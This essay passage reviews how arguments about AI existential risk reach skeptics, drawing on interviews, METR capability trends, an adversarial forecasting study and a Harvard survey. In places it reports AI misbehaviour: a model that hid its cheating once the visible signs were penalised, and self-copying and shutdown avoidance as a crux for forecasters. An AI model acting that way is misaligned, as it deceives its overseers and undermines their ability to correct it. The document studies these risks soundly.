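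One interviewee noted that AI safety had become a close second to global health in Open Philanthropy's grants, and wanted a justification "in proportion to its resource outlay". Another objected to prizes of thousands of dollars for imagining hypothetical AI worlds, given how many children the money could save. Garfinkel thought EAs might have made significant errors in reasoning about AI, but that the movement's spending may still not have been too high, because so few people worked on AI safety in 2017. He added that EAs should be nervous if they had made the right decisions for the wrong reasons. The interviewee who wanted a justification would probably agree.

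### What the arguments took for granted

One interviewee said that AI safety arguments start from narrow systems, which are good at one kind of task, and "take for granted" that the jump to a general system is not that hard. Another said that people silently assume AGI will come in 30 to 60 years. When this interviewee objected that it would take longer and leave time to solve the safety problems, the others replied that the argument held anyway.

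This last dispute comes from mixing two conclusions. The believers are right that the danger doesn't depend on the date, since AGI could be equally dangerous in 2050 or 2150. But the interviewee is right that the date matters to the case for spending heavily on AI safety now, ahead of nuclear war or bioweapons. The figure of 30 to 60 years also has some support. Field cites two surveys of AI researchers that gave median dates of 2060 and 2061 for human-level AI, just under 40 years after the interviews.

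Garfinkel questioned other assumptions. He no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still saw AI safety as a high priority. In the classic picture, a very capable AI appears suddenly, and its developers must already have solved the separate problem of giving it the right goals. Garfinkel argued that goals and abilities develop together during training. Someone who trains a cleaning robot only to minimize dust will probably notice the mistake before the robot can open a door, and long before it could take over the world.

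If progress is gradual, developers will also train large numbers of systems over many years and can learn from their mistakes. A catastrophe would then require promising safety methods to still produce murderous systems without anyone noticing in time. A commenter objected that an AI might seem safe while weak and turn dangerous only once powerful. Garfinkel replied that he would expect failed or harmless attempts at deception first.

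The OpenAI case supports both sides. The developer caught a model hiding its behavior well before any catastrophe, as Garfinkel expected. But after the researchers penalized the visible signs, those signs became rarer while much of the cheating continued, so early warning signs can become less common even when the problem remains.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected to the suggestion that nobody had examined these assumptions before, and linked to earlier posts and comments that had raised problems with the classic arguments. Dai was still pessimistic about AI, for reasons those arguments mostly didn't capture. Garfinkel agreed that others had come first, and named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, who had written good critiques more than a decade earlier.

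This made the history more puzzling to Garfinkel. He remembered longtermist EAs feeling strongly, a few years earlier, that the risk was very high and that all existing criticisms were weak. Opinions had since softened, but many of the arguments that changed them could have been published more than a decade earlier, and some had been. New evidence therefore could not be the whole explanation. He concluded that "something went wrong, epistemically", but was not sure what. Another commenter, who moved in the same circles, remembered a wide range of views as early as 2016 and thought the mix had changed more because new people joined than because people changed their minds.

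If Garfinkel's memory is right, many believers had missed existing objections, just as Trötzmüller thought many skeptics had missed existing answers. A few people had examined the assumptions, but their work did not reach much of the movement.

### How far away AGI seems now

One interviewee told Trötzmüller that if AGI were about 20 years away, or around 2042, then "let's invest a lot of effort, even if it's not likely to succeed".

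METR tracks AI progress with the 50% time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which a model should succeed half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

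Even specialists have struggled to predict AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The November figure is closer to the January prediction, but it comes from different tasks, so we can't use it to tell which prediction was better.

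METR's time horizon estimates are less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Software tasks with checkable answers are also the easiest for AI to learn. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

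Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work looks very different from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, METR's chart implies time horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If benchmark and real-work horizons both doubled every 3.6 months, real work would lag by only about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the chart would predict, so the lag may keep growing.

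Forecasts therefore still vary widely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI takes over the work of improving AI, less than a year away. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Even that date is within the interviewee's 20 years, though a median leaves a 50% chance that full automation comes after 2040. The evidence doesn't prove that AGI is close, but someone who would have invested heavily on a 20-year timeline has much better reason to do so now than in 2022.

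### The question about a ban

Another interviewee had never really been given an answer to why, if the risk is so great, nobody was discussing "a total ban on AI development". The question is a good test of whether people have thought through their beliefs, and there were reasonable answers to it. A ban might be impossible to enforce, as a different interviewee argued by pointing to rogue researchers who ignore the rules. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% to 1%, as Garfinkel did, can also consistently support safety research but oppose a ban, because AI might do enormous good.

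People who think the risk is much higher have a harder time explaining why they wouldn't want to stop, and some now say they do want to. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. This prohibition would be narrower than the interviewee's total ban, since it would leave other AI development alone.

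## What did Trötzmüller propose, and does better communication change minds?

Trötzmüller concluded from the interviews that "there is demand for better communication of AI safety arguments". He therefore advised considering what lies behind every objection, even a factually wrong one. For example, if someone says that people can just switch a dangerous AI off, an introduction to AI safety should probably address that early.

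Several interviewees asked for clearer explanations. But Trötzmüller did not try to persuade anyone, so the interviews can't show how often a better explanation would change someone's mind.

### The three project ideas

Trötzmüller most wanted to start a library of arguments modeled on Skeptical Science, a website that answers common objections to climate science. He particularly liked that the site offers answers at several levels of difficulty, so beginners and specialists can find ones that suit them.

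He also suggested a "support hotline" where EAs from outside the field could ask questions and get referred to the right reading. The organization AI Safety Support already offered something similar to people considering moving into the field.

The last idea was to repeat the interviews using Double Crux, a method in which two people look for the point their disagreement depends on. Trötzmüller would bring many more counterarguments than before and keep going until it was clear what would change the interviewee's mind.

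The commenter Marshall liked the Double Crux idea but doubted that Skeptical Science was a good model, since that site exists largely to rebut misinformation on a question where scientists agree. Marshall asked whether experts agreed as strongly about AI, and whether anyone had thoroughly refuted the skeptics' best arguments. If not, Marshall wanted more foundational work first, such as further interviews or a plain-language debate between prominent skeptics and proponents. Eli Rose replied that experts don't agree, and Marshall added that educating skeptics suits a mature field, but a young field gains more from engaging with them.

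Marshall's objection is a good one, because a site built to correct mistakes has no obvious place for an objection that turns out to be right. But some objections come from simple misunderstandings, and clearing those up doesn't require expert consensus. A commenter, Raphaël S, proposed mapping the arguments and counterarguments on Kialo, a web app for this purpose. That might have helped clear up misunderstandings while leaving room for valid objections, since skeptics could have added their own replies.

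### The interactive guide

Trötzmüller's next project resembled the library more than the debates. In *AI Safety Arguments* (February 2023), he announced an interactive guide, written with guidance and additional text from the researcher Vael Gates. It drew mostly on Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers and less on Trötzmüller's own with 22 EAs. According to *Interviews*, a web page about Gates's project, 92 of the researchers were randomly selected from submissions to two large machine learning conferences. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes (*Predicting research interest in AI alignment*).

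The guide has five chapters:

1. When developers will build generally capable AI systems
2. The alignment problem, or why AI systems don't always do what people want
3. Instrumental incentives, such as a system's reasons to avoid shutdown
4. Threat models, or how AI might be dangerous
5. Pursuing safety work

Each chapter begins with an argument, and readers mark whether they agree. A reader might reject the argument about alignment, for instance, because developers will test a system before they release it. Some of the researchers had raised this objection with Gates, and it has its own page in the guide. The reader picks the objection from a list and can then read an article with possible counterarguments. After marking whether the counterarguments are plausible, the reader returns to the start of the chapter and can continue to the next one at any time. The chapter on threat models is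 a short interlude without counterarguments. At the end, readers can compare their answers with the average visitor's.

This format only partly avoids the problem that Marshall raised. The guide's stated aim was to help readers understand their own perspective, not necessarily to convince them. But as Trötzmüller describes it, only readers who disagree go on to choose an objection, so someone who agrees for bad reasons may never come across one. None of the chapters is about deference, status or money either, so an interviewee who thought EAs believe in AI risk for the prestige would find little about that in the guide.

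Trötzmüller thought parts of the guide's argumentation could be more rigorous. Trötzmüller and Gates both liked the interactive format but said it can't replace a real conversation, because readers have only a few options to choose from and then "get lots of text trying to counter their arguments". They wondered whether this would make some readers more resistant, and whether the guide might do more harm than good.

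### What became of the projects

The guide was still online in some form at the end of 2025, but probably nobody was updating it. It first appeared on AI Risk Discussions, a website for technical readers that also hosted 83 of Gates's interview transcripts. The site later passed to Arkose, a nonprofit founded by Gates, which closed in 2025 for lack of funding. An archived copy of the interviews page from December 2025 lists the guide.

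Trötzmüller and Gates had also let Stampy's AI Safety Info reuse their text. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started this interactive collection of questions and answers about existential risk from AI. It had 280 answers online at its soft launch and hundreds more in draft, making it the closest thing to the library Trötzmüller had imagined.

Stampy was still publishing in early 2026. Alignment Research Feed, which lists new work on AI safety, has a Stampy article dated 26 February. But the project's fundraiser, *Keep Stampy Alive*, began with the words "Stampy is about to die". The project had cut its monthly spending from $12,000 to $6,000 and wanted to raise $40,000. By May 2026 it had raised $395, which would cover about two days of spending.

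AI Safety Support, the closest thing to the hotline, had also closed. A commenter on *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* asked whether the cause was burnout or a lack of funds, and was told it was both.

These closures don't show that the outreach failed to persuade people. Arkose had applied to every major funder of this kind of work and received little or no feedback, so nobody outside the funders knows why they turned it down. Arkose guessed that they feared poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety.

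### What AI researchers responded to

Under the original post, a commenter, Marcel D, asked for research on which arguments about AI risk persuade which audiences. Gates's interviews provide some evidence. When Gates followed up with the researchers five to six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

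That is a lot for a conversation of an hour or less. But the researchers judged the effect themselves, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs doesn't necessarily mean the person became more worried about AI.

Arkose later held one-on-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals. Of the 52% who gave feedback, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which is about 40% of all participants. Only 2.3% of the professionals whom Arkose contacted each week responded, and those who did were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues.

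Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, also tested written and recorded introductions. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they had about 28 researchers go through the same eight pieces in a set order. The researchers rated each piece on three seven-point scales, for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. The overall ranking, from best to worst, was:

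1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI*
2. Gates's talk about the interviews
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to take an interest in AI safety
4. John Schulman's answers to frequent arguments about alignment
5. A short essay by Stuart Russell
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's post on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning
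8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI

Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, who came last, are favorites among EAs. Quadratic Reciprocity thought Cotra's post would have persuaded them as a skeptic. The researchers wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches and emphasis on fear. So EAs may be bad at guessing what will appeal to people outside the movement.

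But people can like a piece without changing their minds. Several commenters on LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and never explicitly claims that AI could be an existential risk. One wrote that an article on an entirely different subject could have won. If researchers prefer the pieces that leave out the alarming conclusion, they may object to the conclusion itself rather than to how people explain it.

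The exact order is also not very reliable. A commenter calculated that the difference in liking between the top two pieces (5.7 and 5.4) could easily be due to chance. The researchers knew who had written each piece, so some may have rated the author's standing in their field as much as the argument.

### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the closest thing to Trötzmüller's Double Crux idea, though he had no part in it. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) summarized the study. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reported it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December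 2025.

FRI brought together 11 people who were skeptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by people in EA and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and argued with each other online and in video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

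The skeptics and the concerned group hardly converged on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments account for only part of that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

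This is the best evidence against poor communication as a general explanation for skepticism. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, yet their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant fields by 2100, a question on which many of Trötzmüller's interviewees disagreed with believers in AI risk.

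The two groups disagreed more about what would happen after that. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and expected AI to displace humans around 2450 as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this around 2045, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

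However, the skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being. Many skeptics found even their own estimates for this century worryingly high.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. If so, the skeptics would worry more, because they wanted real demonstrations and not just theory. If not, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have improved for years without these dangers appearing.

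But on average, the answer would only reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%. An example from Jhrosenberg and colleagues shows why even an informative question can leave most of a disagreement in place. Suppose that a skeptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%:

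0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

Even after a yes, which more than triples the estimate, this skeptic would still be far below the concerned group's 20%.

The METR question runs until 2030, and there is no public sign that FRI has resolved it early. The cheating that OpenAI and METR have found in AI models doesn't settle it, because cheating on a task is very different from escaping human control.

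The researchers also considered why both groups would learn so much from seeing their peers change their minds. They think the more likely reason is that participants would suspect their peers had seen surprising new evidence, rather than want to fit in. That is reasonable as long as the peers responded to evidence and not to each other, since copied judgements add little information.

The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it provides little evidence about undecided people. It is also not unusual for such opponents to change their views so little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

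### One evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 reached a very different audience. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

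Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times. Those who changed it had mostly known less about the subject:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
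| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

One further person had heard nothing at all before.

The pattern is plausible, but there were only ten experts. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people who had heard a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. People also rated their own knowledge, and they did so after the event. Someone who had just heard several new arguments may have realized that they knew less than they thought.

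The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the estimates would have changed if the same people had attended a different talk or just answered the survey twice. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, even in an anonymous survey. Soares also had an interest in the result because he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

The audience was unusual too. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares had told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably explains some of the difference. But many attendees had presumably come because they were already worried, so the event shows very little about how skeptics would react.

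### Newcomers and informed opponents

These results suggest that explanation can sway people who are new to the arguments but has little effect on opponents who already understand them. Gates's interviewees fit this pattern. Although they were experts in machine learning, only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so for many of them the conversation was an introduction to the subject.

Time spent can't be the main reason for the difference, because newcomers changed their views more after an hour at Harvard than FRI's skeptics did after 80 hours of work.

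But the studies also differed in how people were selected. FRI chose people who disagreed, while Soares spoke to people who had decided to come and hear him. A better test would randomly assign skeptics with different levels of knowledge to a conversation about AI risk or about something else, and ask for their views again months later.

Communication can also change people's minds without making their beliefs more accurate. At Harvard, people who had known only a little became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after an evening with one advocate and a moderator. The added confidence is good only if the advocate is right.

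Few of Trötzmüller's interviewees were complete newcomers. A clearer introduction might still have helped many of the less experienced ones, but the most experienced were probably closer to FRI's skeptics, who wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated.
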